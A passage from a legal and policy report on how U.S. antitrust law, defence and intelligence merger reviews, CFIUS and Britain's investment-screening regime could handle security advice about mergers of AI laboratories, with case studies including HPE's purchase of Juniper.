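*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) might seem to help the FTC more. The Supreme Court found that the government had acted arbitrarily in repealing a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Among the faults the Court listed was relying on factors that Congress did not intend the agency to consider. Without a weight clause, FTC commissioners who condemned the outsider's purchase because of its poor security would commit that fault. With the clause, they could answer that Congress had told them to consider security.

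That would not be enough to win, because the commissioners would still have to find that the purchase may lessen competition. *State Farm* also has little bearing on the FTC's other choices. *Heckler v. Chaney* generally shields a decision not to sue from judicial review, and in federal court the judge decides independently whether the merger is lawful. *State Farm* would matter most in merger cases brought in-house, which the FTC has stopped bringing.

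The companies could argue, more boldly, that the AI statute had partly repealed Section 7 by implication. The Philadelphia banks made the same argument about the Bank Merger Act, under which the Comptroller had already considered competition. Brennan replied that courts strongly disfavour implied repeals of antitrust law and find them only where the two laws are plainly incompatible.

He compared two earlier cases. In one, the Civil Aeronautics Board could enforce its own competition standard against airlines and exempt many of their transactions from antitrust law, so the Court did not apply the Sherman Act. In the other, the Federal Power Commission had considered competition before it approved a merger, but its approval did not protect the merger from Section 7. The Comptroller was more like the Power Commission. Congress had not told him to give competition "any particular weight", he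 did not have to hold a hearing, and the Act did not specifically provide for judicial review of his decision.

A substantial-weight clause would supply the missing instruction about weight, but with the roles reversed, because the competition authority would be weighing a security opinion. The security agency would gain no power to enforce antitrust law or exempt anyone from it, so its approval would protect a merger no better than the Comptroller's did.

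*Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) is more favourable to an implied exemption. Investors accused investment banks of conspiring to make them pay extra for shares in newly listed companies. The Supreme Court threw out the antitrust case as clearly incompatible with securities law. The Court reasoned that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had authority over the conduct and was using it, that share offerings were central to what the SEC regulated, and that antitrust courts might have imposed different rules. It also worried that fear of jury verdicts would lead banks to avoid conduct that the SEC permitted.

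An agency that only gives advice creates no such conflict, because the FTC can take the advice seriously and still sue. The argument would be stronger if the agency issued permits. Suppose that an agency with the powers in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill suspended the 10 percent laboratory's permit and approved the transfer of its weights to the 15 percent firm as the only safe holder. An antitrust judge who blocked the transfer would forbid what the expert agency had approved. Even then, the companies would have to explain why the weights could not go to someone other than a close rival.

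Congress has changed the merger test by statute before, for banks. In *Philadelphia National Bank*, Justice Harlan argued in dissent that Congress had chosen in 1960 to make competition only one of several factors in bank mergers, and that the majority had frustrated this choice. Three years after the ruling, Congress amended the Bank Merger Act. Banking agencies may now approve a merger that lessens competition if its benefits to the "convenience and needs" of the community clearly outweigh the harm, and a court that hears an antitrust challenge must apply the same standard. A clause that mentions only the weight of advice does not change the test for either the agency or the court.

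### The Latta amendment as a contrast

The amendment that Representative Latta offered in June 2026 would also change antitrust law explicitly, though the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives is marked as a discussion draft. It would exempt companies that share information about AI security risks or provide other assistance. Companies could also agree to delay a model's training or release to address those risks, if they first described the risk and the planned restriction in writing to the Attorney General and the FTC.

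Latta's list of risks overlaps with what an AI security agency would look for in a merger. The list includes help with biological or cyber weapons, models that escape human control, and model weights that a hostile state could steal. But a company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of what it exchanged served another purpose.

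This is why the exemption would not cover mergers. "Assistance" includes personnel and "other resources", so a company could lend its security engineers to a rival. It could not hire the rival's whole research team and call that assistance, because it would also want the team to build products. A buyer that wanted the rival's customers could not use the exemption either.

The competition authorities would keep a great deal of control, because the exemption would disappear if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that the companies were not acting in good faith or were "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Companies could be unsure whether they were protected, since the same officials who received their notice could later withdraw the protection. Unlike a weight clause, the draft gives a security agency no say in the decision.

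If Congress adopted the amendment, the case for the two laboratories' merger would be weaker, because the 15 percent firm could help the 10 percent firm protect its weights while they continued to compete. Like the Philadelphia banks, which could have opened branches instead, the laboratories would struggle to show that they had to merge.

### Safety as a kind of quality

An authority might avoid the conflict by treating safety as part of competition. The 2023 guidelines, as the California Law Revision Commission quotes them, describe competition as rivalry that leads companies to lower prices, "enhance quality and resiliency" and innovate. Customers such as banks and hospitals may prefer a model that is hard to hijack and a supplier that is unlikely to leak their data. If two laboratories compete to be the safest, a merger could weaken their incentive to keep improving safety, and Section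 7 would cover that harm.

This could strengthen the case against some mergers. Suppose the 15 and 10 percent firms were the only two that hospitals considered safe enough to use. The FTC might define a narrower market of models for hospitals, in which the two firms were each other's main rivals. The security agency could help show which models belonged in that market, and its evidence might then count against a merger it had recommended.

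The approach does little to stop the outsider's purchase. A careless owner might make the 10 percent firm's model worse, but Section 7 does not forbid a company from making its own product worse. Hospitals could switch to one of the other four suppliers, and the same number of firms would compete for their business as before the purchase.

Treating safety as part of a product's quality also leaves out the most serious dangers. A customer who wants an AI model to write software may not care whether it would help a stranger build a biological weapon, and the stranger's victims are not customers. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. Competition can make it worse if customers prefer a model with fewer restrictions. An authority that relied on the quality argument would protect the safety that buyers pay for and overlook the harm to outsiders, which would concern an AI security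 agency most.

The argument is no easier to make for companies defending a merger. The two laboratories could claim that better protection of the weights improves their product, but they would have to meet the usual conditions for claimed benefits and show that enough of the gain reached customers to prevent harm to competition overall. A smaller chance of theft is also far harder to measure than a lower price.

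### The FTC's power over unfair competition

Unlike DOJ, the FTC can also enforce Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair methods of competition". The Supreme Court accepted in 1972 that this ban can cover more than the antitrust laws do. In a 2022 policy statement, the commissioners claimed broad freedom to act against conduct they considered unfair and likely to harm competitive conditions. In principle, the FTC could treat buying a dangerous laboratory without the means to protect it as unfair.

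This argument is difficult to make because the purchase must be a method of *competition*. A property company that guards model weights badly is careless, but its carelessness doesn't obviously help it compete with rival laboratories. The argument would be stronger if Congress had set minimum security standards and the buyer planned to save money by ignoring them, since it could then undercut competitors who obeyed the law. But that complaint would be about how the buyer ran the laboratory, and the FTC could probably bring it only once there was evidence of the plan or its results.

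Courts have also restrained the FTC when it stretched Section 5. In the 1980s, appeals courts overturned several of its orders because it had not explained clearly enough what made the conduct unfair. In 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down its ban on most non-compete agreements, which also relied on Section 5, and the FTC later dropped its appeal. A weight clause could help the FTC argue that Congress wanted it to consider AI security, but it would still have to explain why the purchase was an unfair way to compete.

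### What a judge would make of the agency's view

If the FTC argued that "competition" in Section 7 includes protection from AI risks, it could not expect a judge to defer to that reading. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. The AI security agency would be in an even weaker position because it would not administer Section 7.

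Courts still defer to an agency's findings of fact after *Loper Bright*. If the FTC ever returned to deciding mergers in-house, an appeals court would have to accept any factual findings supported by substantial evidence. Those findings could include what the security agency had learned about the companies' models.

T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint is a good test of how much weight a judge will give regulators' views when no statute requires it. The deal cut the number of national mobile networks from four to three. DOJ settled on condition that the companies sell Sprint's prepaid business and some radio spectrum to Dish, a satellite television company that would build a new network. The FCC approved the deal after T-Mobile promised to extend its fast 5G service. States led by New York and California sued anyway.

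Judge Victor Marrero ruled for the companies in February 2020. He found that the market shares made the merger presumptively unlawful but that the companies had rebutted the presumption. He gave some weight to the conclusions of DOJ and the FCC, though he did not consider them binding, and he expected competition to survive partly because of the conditions the agencies had obtained. The prediction about Dish turned out badly, and in 2025 Dish's parent company agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX.

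Marrero listened to the regulators because they had evidence about mobile competition. A letter from the AI security agency saying that the merged laboratory would guard its weights better would not help a judge decide whether prices would rise. The agency could be more useful if it had tested the 10 percent firm's next model and found that the firm could not safely release it, because the firm's current share might then exaggerate how strongly it would compete in future. If the tests showed that the model was about to overtake the market leader, they would strengthen the case against the merger.

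S. 3847, a 2022 bill that the U.S. Congress did not pass, included a finding that federal agencies other than the FTC and DOJ may have particular expertise on the competitive effects of an acquisition. The bill's sponsors wanted those agencies to play a stronger role for that reason. Advice on competitive effects would fit easily into a Section 7 case, unlike advice about theft or weapons.

### States and private plaintiffs

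A federal decision not to sue has never bound the states. The FTC accepted a settlement that let two supermarket chains, American Stores and Lucky, merge with some changes, and California sued the day after the FTC's final approval. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that states and private parties can ask a court to order the sale of the acquired business.

States have used this freedom often in the last two years. The California Law Revision Commission lists several cases in which state attorneys general opposed a deal after federal officials had allowed it or settled. These deals include Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of the network equipment maker Juniper Networks and the merger of the television companies Nexstar and Tegna. A state that objected to the two laboratories' merger could do the same.

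California may also adopt its own merger law. One option that the commission's staff drafted in May 2026 would write the presumption from *Philadelphia National Bank* and the 2023 index thresholds into state law. Companies could rebut the presumption by proving either that the deal was unlikely to harm competition, or that any harm was trivial and clearly outweighed by benefits in the same market. With a rise of 300 points, the two laboratories would fall within the presumption. Even if a federal agency believed they would be safer together, that safety would count as a benefit in the market only if customers gained from it.

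Private plaintiffs face more obstacles. They have to show that the loss of competition itself would harm them, so a rival laboratory could not sue merely because it feared that stolen weights would bring stricter regulation for everyone. A hospital that expected to pay more for its AI model after the merger could sue. It would not have to defer to the security agency, and if it won, the judge could order the merged firm to sell the smaller laboratory, perhaps after the laboratory's weights and engineers had moved.

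## What has happened when security agencies advised on mergers?

When a merger involves a major defence contractor, the FTC and DOJ ask the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, how the deal would affect the armed forces. They have promised to give its advice "substantial weight". Intelligence officials have also intervened in at least one merger of commercial technology companies, Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks. A year of litigation over that deal revealed details that normally stay inside the government.

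### How the Pentagon reviews a merger

The Pentagon follows an internal directive when it reviews mergers. An early version, the Department of Defense's *Impact of Mergers or Acquisitions of Major DoD Suppliers on DoD Programs* (1996), replaced a memorandum from the previous year. The department's *Review of Mergers, Acquisitions, Joint Ventures, Investments, and Strategic Alliances* (2017) then replaced the 1996 version. The 2017 directive applies when a deal between American companies involves a "major defense supplier", which means the main contractors for large weapons systems. Officials can extend the term to other contractors, including those whose technology might matter to defence.

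An AI laboratory with a military contract could therefore qualify. The directive also covers investments and strategic alliances, so it might even apply to an acqui-hire.

Pentagon staff consider how a deal would affect national security and innovation, and whether enough bidders would remain for future contracts. They also ask whether the buyer could cut competitors off from a critical supplier, whether it could afford to maintain critical military capabilities, and whether the deal would save the department money. A large customer would ask most of these questions about its suppliers.

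The office responsible for the industrial base drafts the Defense Department's position after consulting the people who use the products, and the general counsel sends it to the FTC or DOJ. The armed services may not send the authorities their own views without permission. This prevents contradictory letters, but the authorities may never learn that the Navy, say, disagreed with the department's position. The department reports any significant effects of the deal but recommends action only if the authority asks. The directive sets no deadline for the assessment and does not require the department to publish it.

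The FTC and DOJ made their promise of "substantial weight" in a joint statement in April 2016, when the Pentagon was asking Congress for the power to approve or reject defence mergers itself, separately from the antitrust review. Inside Government Contracts' *FTC and DOJ Question DoD's Proposed National Security Trump Card* (2016) treats the statement as their answer to that request. The Pentagon in effect accepted the promise in place of a veto. It welcomed the statement and said that it would withdraw its proposal, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC and DOJ Issue Joint Statement on Preserving Competition* (2016).

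*Preserving Competition in the Defense Industry* (Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission, 2016) commits the two antitrust authorities to giving weight to the Pentagon's assessment where the Pentagon has special expertise, such as on national security, but leaves them the final decision on whether to challenge a merger. The Department of Justice described this commitment as a long-standing practice in an accompanying press release (2016). Because it is a policy and not a statute, the authorities could abandon it without asking Congress.

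The authorities also assumed that competition supports national security, reasoning that a merger which leaves the Pentagon with fewer suppliers weakens innovation. They said much less about mergers that lessen competition but that the Pentagon wants for security reasons.

Until recently the Pentagon relied on the FTC and DOJ to forward merger filings. Congress changed this in the defence act for fiscal year 2024, after the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found weaknesses in the department's merger reviews. Mondaq's *New Guidance for Defense Sector M&A Review* explains that under guidance of February 2, 2026, companies must notify the department of certain deals at the same time as the competition authorities. According to the Department of War, the duty applies to companies that must make a premerger filing. An acqui-hire that needs no filing therefore needs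 no notice to the Pentagon, even if the directive would allow the Pentagon to review it.

### Four defence deals

The first well-known case predates the directive. Alliant Techsystems and Olin were the only two makers of 120-millimetre ammunition for the Army's main tanks, and Alliant agreed to buy Olin's ammunition business. The FTC persuaded a federal judge to grant a preliminary injunction in November 1992, and the companies abandoned the deal. It would have left the Army facing a monopoly, so the competition case was strong without any security argument. The Pentagon didn't yet have its present procedure for settling on one official view, so the case is a poor guide to how the FTC treats a formal assessment.

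In 2001 General Dynamics tried to buy Newport News Shipbuilding. They were the only two companies that could build nuclear submarines for the Navy. General Dynamics promised large savings from combining the shipyards, and the government would have received much of the benefit. The Pentagon still opposed the deal because it wanted to keep two submarine builders. DOJ sued in October, and General Dynamics withdrew before trial. The Pentagon accepted a competing bid from Northrop Grumman, which bought Newport News instead.

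The Pentagon took the opposite side when Boeing and Lockheed Martin decided to combine their rocket businesses in a joint venture, the United Launch Alliance. At the time, only these two companies could launch the government's medium and heavy satellites. The Pentagon wanted to keep both families of rockets flying, so that a fault in one would not ground its satellites, and thought a single venture would make this more secure. The FTC concluded that the venture would harm competition, but let it go ahead in October 2006 under a settlement that required the venture to treat other satellite makers fairly and the companies to protect their rivals' confidential information.

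The FTC publicly acknowledged that the Pentagon considered the security benefits greater than the loss of competition. This is the clearest example of a security body persuading a competition authority to allow a deal the authority believed was anticompetitive. The Pentagon then had almost no choice of launch company until SpaceX qualified to compete for its satellites in 2015. No one can know whether two separate companies would have survived that long without the merger.

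In January 2022 the FTC sued to block Lockheed Martin's $4.4 billion purchase of Aerojet Rocketdyne, which made missile engines for Lockheed and for competitors such as Raytheon. The FTC feared that Lockheed would use the purchase to raise its competitors' costs or slow their supplies. Lockheed abandoned the deal less than three weeks after the suit. The Pentagon did not publish its assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether the FTC followed it. L3Harris, a defence company that did not compete with Lockheed as Raytheon did, bought Aerojet in 2023 without a challenge. The FTC's argument would also apply if a model developer bought an AI chip maker that it and its competitors depend on.

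### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells servers and networking equipment, agreed in January 2024 to buy its competitor Juniper Networks for about $14 billion. DOJ sued to block the purchase on January 30, 2025. In *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), Judge Casey Pitts of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reconstructed what happened next from testimony, emails and court filings.

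The market was wireless networks for large organisations. Cisco led it, followed by HPE and then Juniper, and the three together had more than 70 percent. Juniper had been growing fast since it bought Mist Systems, a start-up whose software uses machine learning to manage networks. Juniper's North American share rose from 1.7 percent in 2019 to 10.7 percent in 2024. HPE started an internal programme called "Beat Mist" to help its staff compete.

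DOJ's expert calculated that the merged company would have 26.7 percent of the American market and that the concentration index would rise by 343 points to 3,874. HPE's own expert put the rise at 331 points. Either increase is several times the threshold at which the 2023 guidelines presume a merger illegal. But the combined share was below the 30 percent at which the Supreme Court presumed a merger illegal in *Philadelphia National Bank*, which gave HPE some hope of winning at trial.

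HPE hired three outside advisers in January 2025 to lobby the new administration. William Levi had been chief of staff to the Attorney General in Trump's first term. Mike Davis was an old friend of Gail Slater, who was about to head the Antitrust Division, and had publicly praised the lawsuit when DOJ filed it. Arthur Schwartz reportedly had connections to the Vice President and the director of the CIA, and he focused on the security agencies.

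On May 21, Schwartz and John Schultz, HPE's chief operating and legal officer, met the CIA's deputy director and the Pentagon's head of policy. Schwartz later spoke to the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe. Schultz testified that he and HPE's chief executive had also talked to the chief information officer of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications.

Meanwhile, the Antitrust Division turned down HPE's offer to license the software behind Mist to another company. Its lawyers thought this would leave the merged company's market share unchanged, and they asked HPE to sell Juniper's networking business for offices and campuses, including its wireless products. HPE refused, but on June 4 it added an offer to sell Instant On, a line of wireless equipment aimed mainly at smaller businesses. Slater was unimpressed when the two sides met the next day. She also disputed HPE's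 argument that building a "national champion" would help national security.

HPE then took its case to DOJ officials above the division. It told the court that it had feared the division was "not taking the national security benefits of the transaction seriously". Schultz and Levi discussed national security with DOJ's chief of staff, Chad Mizelle, at a meeting on June 18. About a week later Stanley Woodward, the acting associate attorney general, took over the negotiations. The division's staff were still preparing for trial when HPE's lawyers told them that the two sides had a deal.

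The parties filed the settlement on June 27, less than two weeks before trial was due to start. HPE agreed to sell Instant On and to auction a licence for the Mist software, and up to 30 engineers and 25 salespeople could move to the buyer of the licence. Instant On had about 0.1 percent of the market, according to estimates that the states' expert, Carl Shapiro, took from DOJ's expert. HPE had also offered to hold its prices for a year and to invest more than $70 billion in the United States over five years, but DOJ left both promises out of the settlement.

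### The dispute over lobbying

DOJ fired two of Slater's deputies, Roger Alford and William Rinner, in July 2025 for what it called insubordination. Alford testified that he later learned the firing was punishment for objecting to the settlement. He also testified that Slater told him Davis had threatened to destroy her job if she did not approve it. Slater resigned in February 2026.

The states that opposed the settlement gathered most of this evidence, and Pitts noted that HPE and DOJ did not meaningfully contest their account of the negotiations. A reader could accept that account and still think the settlement reasonable, because DOJ's leaders can overrule the Antitrust Division, and Pitts mentioned that the division's staff may have advised against suing. The Mercatus Center (2025), a research institute that favours free markets, argued in a public comment that DOJ should never have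 challenged the merger.

### What the intelligence agencies reportedly said

The court record shows whom HPE met, but the evidence of what security officials then told DOJ comes mostly from the press. Axios' *Scoop* (2025), published on July 30, cited unnamed officials who said the intelligence community had persuaded DOJ that the merger was essential to helping American business compete with Huawei, the Chinese networking company. After talking to senior intelligence officials, Attorney General Pam Bondi reportedly came to believe that the United States had a strong interest in keeping its allies away from Chinese equipment.

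*HPE's merger with Juniper Networks was approved by the White House* (Edwards, 2025) relies on a single unnamed source, who said that the merged company would be the only American one to offer as complete a range of equipment as Huawei and called it a "bulwark". Huawei declined to comment to Edwards and has long denied that China uses its equipment to spy on the West. Pitts mentioned that the CIA's director and other intelligence officials had supported HPE, but he cited a newspaper report, not an exhibit.

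DOJ has confirmed that it received security advice on the HPE-Juniper merger and took it into account. A spokesperson's statement, quoted in part in MLex's *HPE-Juniper resolution based on merits, considered national security concerns, US DOJ says* (2025), attributed the outcome to the merits, including security concerns that the intelligence community had raised directly with DOJ's leaders. The government has not released a written assessment showing which agency gave the advice or on what evidence.

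The officials made the same argument as HPE. In July 2025 the companies disclosed that they had told DOJ that national security favoured a settlement (Fortes 2025, *HPE, Juniper told DOJ national security interests supported settlement*). HPE had been putting its case to the CIA and the Pentagon since at least May. The public record doesn't establish whether the officials studied the question and agreed with HPE or repeated what its lobbyists told them.

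The argument that the merger would help counter Huawei is open to doubt. DOJ's case was about wireless networks in the United States, while the fear of Huawei concerned customers abroad. The division's counteroffer would have let HPE keep much of Juniper, including products unrelated to Wi-Fi, and nobody has explained publicly why countering Huawei required the Wi-Fi business as well. The American Economic Liberties Project, an antimonopoly group, told DOJ that the merger would concentrate the supply of technology in fewer hands, which is itself a security problem. On the other side, allied governments may prefer to buy a whole network from one company, in which case a gap in HPE's range could have sent some of them to Huawei.

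### The states and the judge

The Tunney Act, which Congress passed in 1974 after a scandal over a settlement by the Nixon administration, requires a judge to find that a DOJ antitrust settlement is in the public interest before approving it. The company must also disclose its contacts with the government about the settlement, and DOJ must describe the alternatives it considered.

Nineteen states and the District of Columbia sent DOJ a comment opposing the HPE settlement. In October 2025, twelve states and the District asked to join the case, and Judge Pitts let them join, question witnesses and collect documents. In January 2026 he refused to stop HPE from combining its business with Juniper's while he reviewed the settlement. He saw no threat of irreparable harm to competition, according to Bloomberg's *HPE-Juniper Integration Allowed as Judge Reviews Settlement*. HPE had completed the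 purchase the previous summer, and its lawyer said the integration was already well advanced.

Pitts ruled on August 12, 2026, that both sides had broken the disclosure rules. HPE had not reported the contacts with the CIA, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency. It argued that those conversations had not been about the settlement, but the act covers any communication "concerning or relevant to" it. DOJ had told the public that its only alternative was a trial, although it had considered much larger asset sales. The states had since brought the missing facts to light, so Pitts did not reject the settlement over these failures.

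He approved the settlement even though he had little doubt that the merger could lessen competition. He reasoned that he could not block the merger himself, and that if he rejected the settlement, DOJ might lose at trial or drop the case without needing his permission. Either way, HPE would keep Juniper with no conditions. He thought the sale of Instant On and the licence might help a new competitor at least a little.

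The security argument that HPE had used to get past the Antitrust Division played no part in the court's review of the settlement. The Tunney Act requires the judge to consider a settlement's effect on "the public generally", so HPE and DOJ could have presented evidence about Huawei. But Pitts wrote that the record contained no evidence of such wider effects apart from the states' complaints about backroom dealing.

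DOJ treated the disclosure failures as unimportant. One of its senior antitrust officials dismissed the states' case as a politically motivated charade, according to *Un juge américain valide le rachat de Juniper par HPE*, an AFP report published by Boursorama. Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reports that some legal experts doubt the act is still an effective check on DOJ's settlements with companies. Pitts left the states free to bring their own case against the merger.

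### Did the authorities follow the advice?

| Deal | Market | Security body's view | What the authority did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliant and Olin, 1992 | Tank ammunition | Came before the Pentagon's present procedure | FTC sued | Judge granted an injunction; companies gave up |
| General Dynamics and Newport News, 2001 | Nuclear submarines | Pentagon opposed | DOJ sued | General Dynamics withdrew |
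| United Launch Alliance, 2006 | Satellite launches | Pentagon supported | FTC settled | Venture went ahead with conditions |
| Lockheed Martin and Aerojet, 2022 | Missile engines | Pentagon did not publish it | FTC sued | Lockheed withdrew |
| HPE and Juniper, 2025 | Wireless networks | Intelligence officials supported | DOJ sued, then settled | Deal closed with modest conditions |

In the three cases where the security body's view is public or widely reported, the antitrust authority took the same position. Three cases are too few to establish how often the two agree, and agreement doesn't prove that the security body influenced the decision. DOJ had a strong antitrust case against the submarine merger and might well have sued if the Pentagon had said nothing. The list also leaves out deals that companies dropped or changed after a private warning, because the Pentagon's reviews are confidential.

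The advice most plausibly changed the result in the launch and networking cases, and both times it helped a deal go through. None of the five cases shows a security body stopping a merger that competition law would have allowed. This fits the criticism that a weight clause would mostly produce more mergers, but the pattern partly reflects which cases become public, since a warning about a lawful deal would seldom lead to a public lawsuit.

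No court has examined the substance of a security body's advice in the cases where it seems to have mattered. General Dynamics withdrew before a trial, the FTC settled the launch case through its own procedure, and Pitts had no security evidence before him. Judges can examine a security judgement when the government uses it directly against a company. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge found the administration's actions against the AI developer, including the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, "illegal and baseless". Advice to a competition authority is harder for courts to examine, especially when it favours the merging companies, who then have no reason to challenge it.

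### One customer or millions

The defence cases are the strongest evidence for deference, but they depend on an unusual kind of market. The FTC and DOJ said in their 2016 statement that they rely on the Pentagon because it is often the only buyer. When the Pentagon says it needs two submarine builders, it is describing harm to a customer, which is what Section 7 is about. It has records of past bids, knows what it plans to order, and will pay the higher price if competition disappears. It can also defend itself in ways ordinary customers cannot, for example by paying a second company to develop a product.

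An AI security agency would have none of these advantages, because laboratories sell to millions of people and companies and the agency would not speak as a customer. Its position would be closer to that of the intelligence officials in the HPE case, who spoke about a commercial market in which they were at most one buyer among many.

The comparison with weapons works better for models that developers build or adapt for the armed forces. If the Pentagon trusted only two laboratories' models with secret work, it could use its existing directive to object to their merger as a customer. The FTC could then receive two security opinions on one deal. The Pentagon might want to keep both suppliers, while the AI security agency might prefer to have the weights in one well-guarded place. A clause that mentioned only the AI agency would give the FTC no guidance on resolving the disagreement.

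## Would a separate security review work better?

The FTC and DOJ can challenge an acquisition in court only on competition grounds, however many security opinions they collect. A government that wants to block deals because they are dangerous can give that decision to a separate body. The United States does this for foreign buyers through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). Britain does it for all buyers in certain sensitive industries, including AI. Companies may then face two reviews of the same deal, by different officials applying different tests.

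### How CFIUS reviews a foreign buyer

The Treasury chairs CFIUS, a committee of government departments. The Department of Justice is a member, so the department that may be reviewing a deal on competition grounds also has a say on security. CFIUS's governing statute, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, covers any purchase that could give a foreign person control of an American business. It also covers some smaller investments, such as a stake in a maker of "critical technologies" that comes with a board seat or access to unpublished technical information. Export controls largely determine which technologies count as critical. The statute also covers arrangements designed to evade review, so it could apply to some acqui-hires by foreign companies.

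Most filings are voluntary, but a filing is mandatory for some investments in critical technology. CFIUS describes the steps in its annual report to Congress for 2025. The companies can send a short declaration, which the committee must answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a 45-day review. During the first 30 days of that review, the Director of National Intelligence must analyse the threat the deal poses. If doubts remain, the committee can investigate for up to 45 more days, and for another 15 in extraordinary circumstances.

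Under a weight clause, an AI security agency would be in a position close to the Director's. The Director sits on the committee without a vote and has no policy role beyond supplying the analysis, which the committee has to keep independent. But the members who receive the analysis apply a security test, so they can act on it. The FTC would receive a security analysis but have to apply a competition test.

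The committee can clear the deal, negotiate or impose conditions, or send the matter to the President, who must announce a decision within 15 days. The President can block the deal after finding credible evidence that the foreign buyer "might take action that threatens to impair the national security". That standard is easier to meet than the reasonable probability of harm that the FTC has to prove under Section 7, and the President doesn't have to prove it to a judge. The government has to go to court only if the companies disobey. However, the President can block the deal only if he or she also finds that other laws, apart from emergency economic powers, don't provide adequate protection.

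Companies filed 207 covered notices in 2025, and CFIUS investigated 114 of them. Companies withdrew 61 notices, refiled 51 of them and abandoned the other ten deals, some for commercial reasons and some because no acceptable safeguard was available. The President decided two cases. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) reports that 12 percent of notices ended with conditions, the same share as the year before. Most of the committee's influence therefore comes from bargaining rather than presidential decisions.

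The clock on these deadlines can restart or pause. Clifford Chance (2026) notes that companies withdrew and refiled 25 percent of notices in 2025, up from 18 percent in 2023, and each new filing restarts the clock. Lapses in government funding also pause it, and CFIUS complains that they did so for more than 120 days in total. CFIUS says it cleared 67 percent of deals in the first 30 or 45 days, not counting the paused days.

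Once CFIUS clears a foreign company's deal, the deal is normally safe from a second security review unless the companies misled the committee or broke a condition. The FTC could still challenge the deal in court on antitrust grounds, because the statute leaves every other federal review unchanged.

### What the companies may see

Congress barred judges from reviewing the President's findings under this statute. In *Ralls*, the courts had to decide whether that bar also applied to a complaint about how he reached them.

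Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four American companies in Oregon to build wind farms on sites near a Navy installation. It notified CFIUS only after the purchase had closed, which the rules allowed. The committee imposed restrictions, and in 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls could send CFIUS its own evidence, but it never learned what evidence the government had. It sued, and the trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning that a buyer who closes without asking first has accepted the risk of a veto.

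The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reversed that decision in July 2014 in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* The court reviewed the procedure but not the President's judgement about security. Ralls already owned the companies under state law, and the Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process. The judges weighed the owner's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest in security, and concluded that Ralls should have received notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it before the President decided.

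The court took this rule from cases about groups that the State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations. In one of them, the group's only property at stake was a small bank account. The court doubted that the group could have changed the Secretary of State's mind, but the group had still been entitled to try.

*Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* (Wakeman, 2014), published two days after the ruling, explained the limits of this right. Classified evidence stays secret. Ralls won partly because it had already completed its purchase, whereas a buyer still waiting for permission may have no property to lose. Wakeman thought some companies might now file late on purpose, or contest the review to the end, to see the evidence. She doubted that many would want to, since a presidential order publicly labels a company a threat to national security. Ralls settled with the government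 in 2015.

The *Ralls* ruling would help companies less if an AI security agency only gave advice. A recommendation to the FTC doesn't take anyone's property, so the companies might have no constitutional right to read it. They could contest it if the FTC sued and used it in court, but not if they gave up the deal before then. Congress would therefore have to write into any weight clause the disclosure that *Ralls* gives to an owner facing a presidential order.

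### The American buyer

None of this applies when an American company buys an American AI laboratory and no foreign investor gains control or special rights, because the President's power depends on what a *foreign person* might do with the business. In *Technology M and A 2026*, a guide for lawyers, Casey, Schiwek and colleagues (2026) list four federal bodies that handle security concerns about investment in technology companies. One is CFIUS, and the others deal with defence contractors' security clearances, arms export registration and telecommunications licences. All four are concerned with foreign investment.

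Newer rules also cover only deals with a foreign connection. *M&A in the AI Era* (Barlow, Kumayama and colleagues, 2025) describes a Treasury programme, in force since January 2025, that restricts American investment in Chinese AI and other sensitive technologies. A Justice Department rule of April 2025 limits deals that would give companies from China, Russia and certain other countries access to Americans' sensitive data. Neither applies when one California company buys another.

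If the hypothetical property company that wanted to buy the smallest of five laboratories were Canadian, CFIUS could demand better protection of the model weights, and the President could block the sale. If it were an Ohio company with equally bad security, the federal government would have no merger power to use. The law treats the buyer's nationality as the source of danger. That makes sense for espionage by the buyer's own government, but much less for theft by someone else, because hackers can exploit bad security wherever the network's owner is incorporated.

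SpaceX's purchase of Cursor was a domestic deal. CFIUS could have reviewed the alleged Chinese stakes in SpaceX if they carried control or access to technology, but that review would have covered SpaceX's investors, not its acquisition of Cursor.

Congress could close the gap by replacing "foreign person" with "buyer" for companies that own powerful models. That short edit would let the President stop one American company from buying another based on findings that no court may review. Supporters of a domestic review should probably look first at Britain, where the minister has broad power but the courts can review how he uses it.

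### Britain's minister and the competition authority

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 took effect in January 2022. Regulations under it name seventeen sensitive sectors. Anyone who acquires more than 25 percent of the shares or votes in a company with specified activities in one of them must notify the government first, whatever the price or the buyer's nationality. White & Case's *UK FDI* explains that the companies can't close the deal until they have clearance. A deal that closes without it is legally void.

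AI is one of the seventeen sectors, but the 2021 regulations define it by use, covering companies that develop AI to identify or track people, objects or events, or for advanced robotics or cybersecurity. A general-purpose model can do some of these things, so its developer would probably have to notify, though the definition wasn't written for such models.

The decision belongs to a minister, currently the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster in the Cabinet Office. The minister can "call in" a deal for detailed review even if nobody had to report it, generally up to five years after closing. To impose an order, the minister must conclude that a risk to national security has arisen or would arise, on the balance of probabilities, and that the order is necessary and proportionate. A final order may set conditions on an acquisition, prohibit it or unwind it (UK government, 2022).

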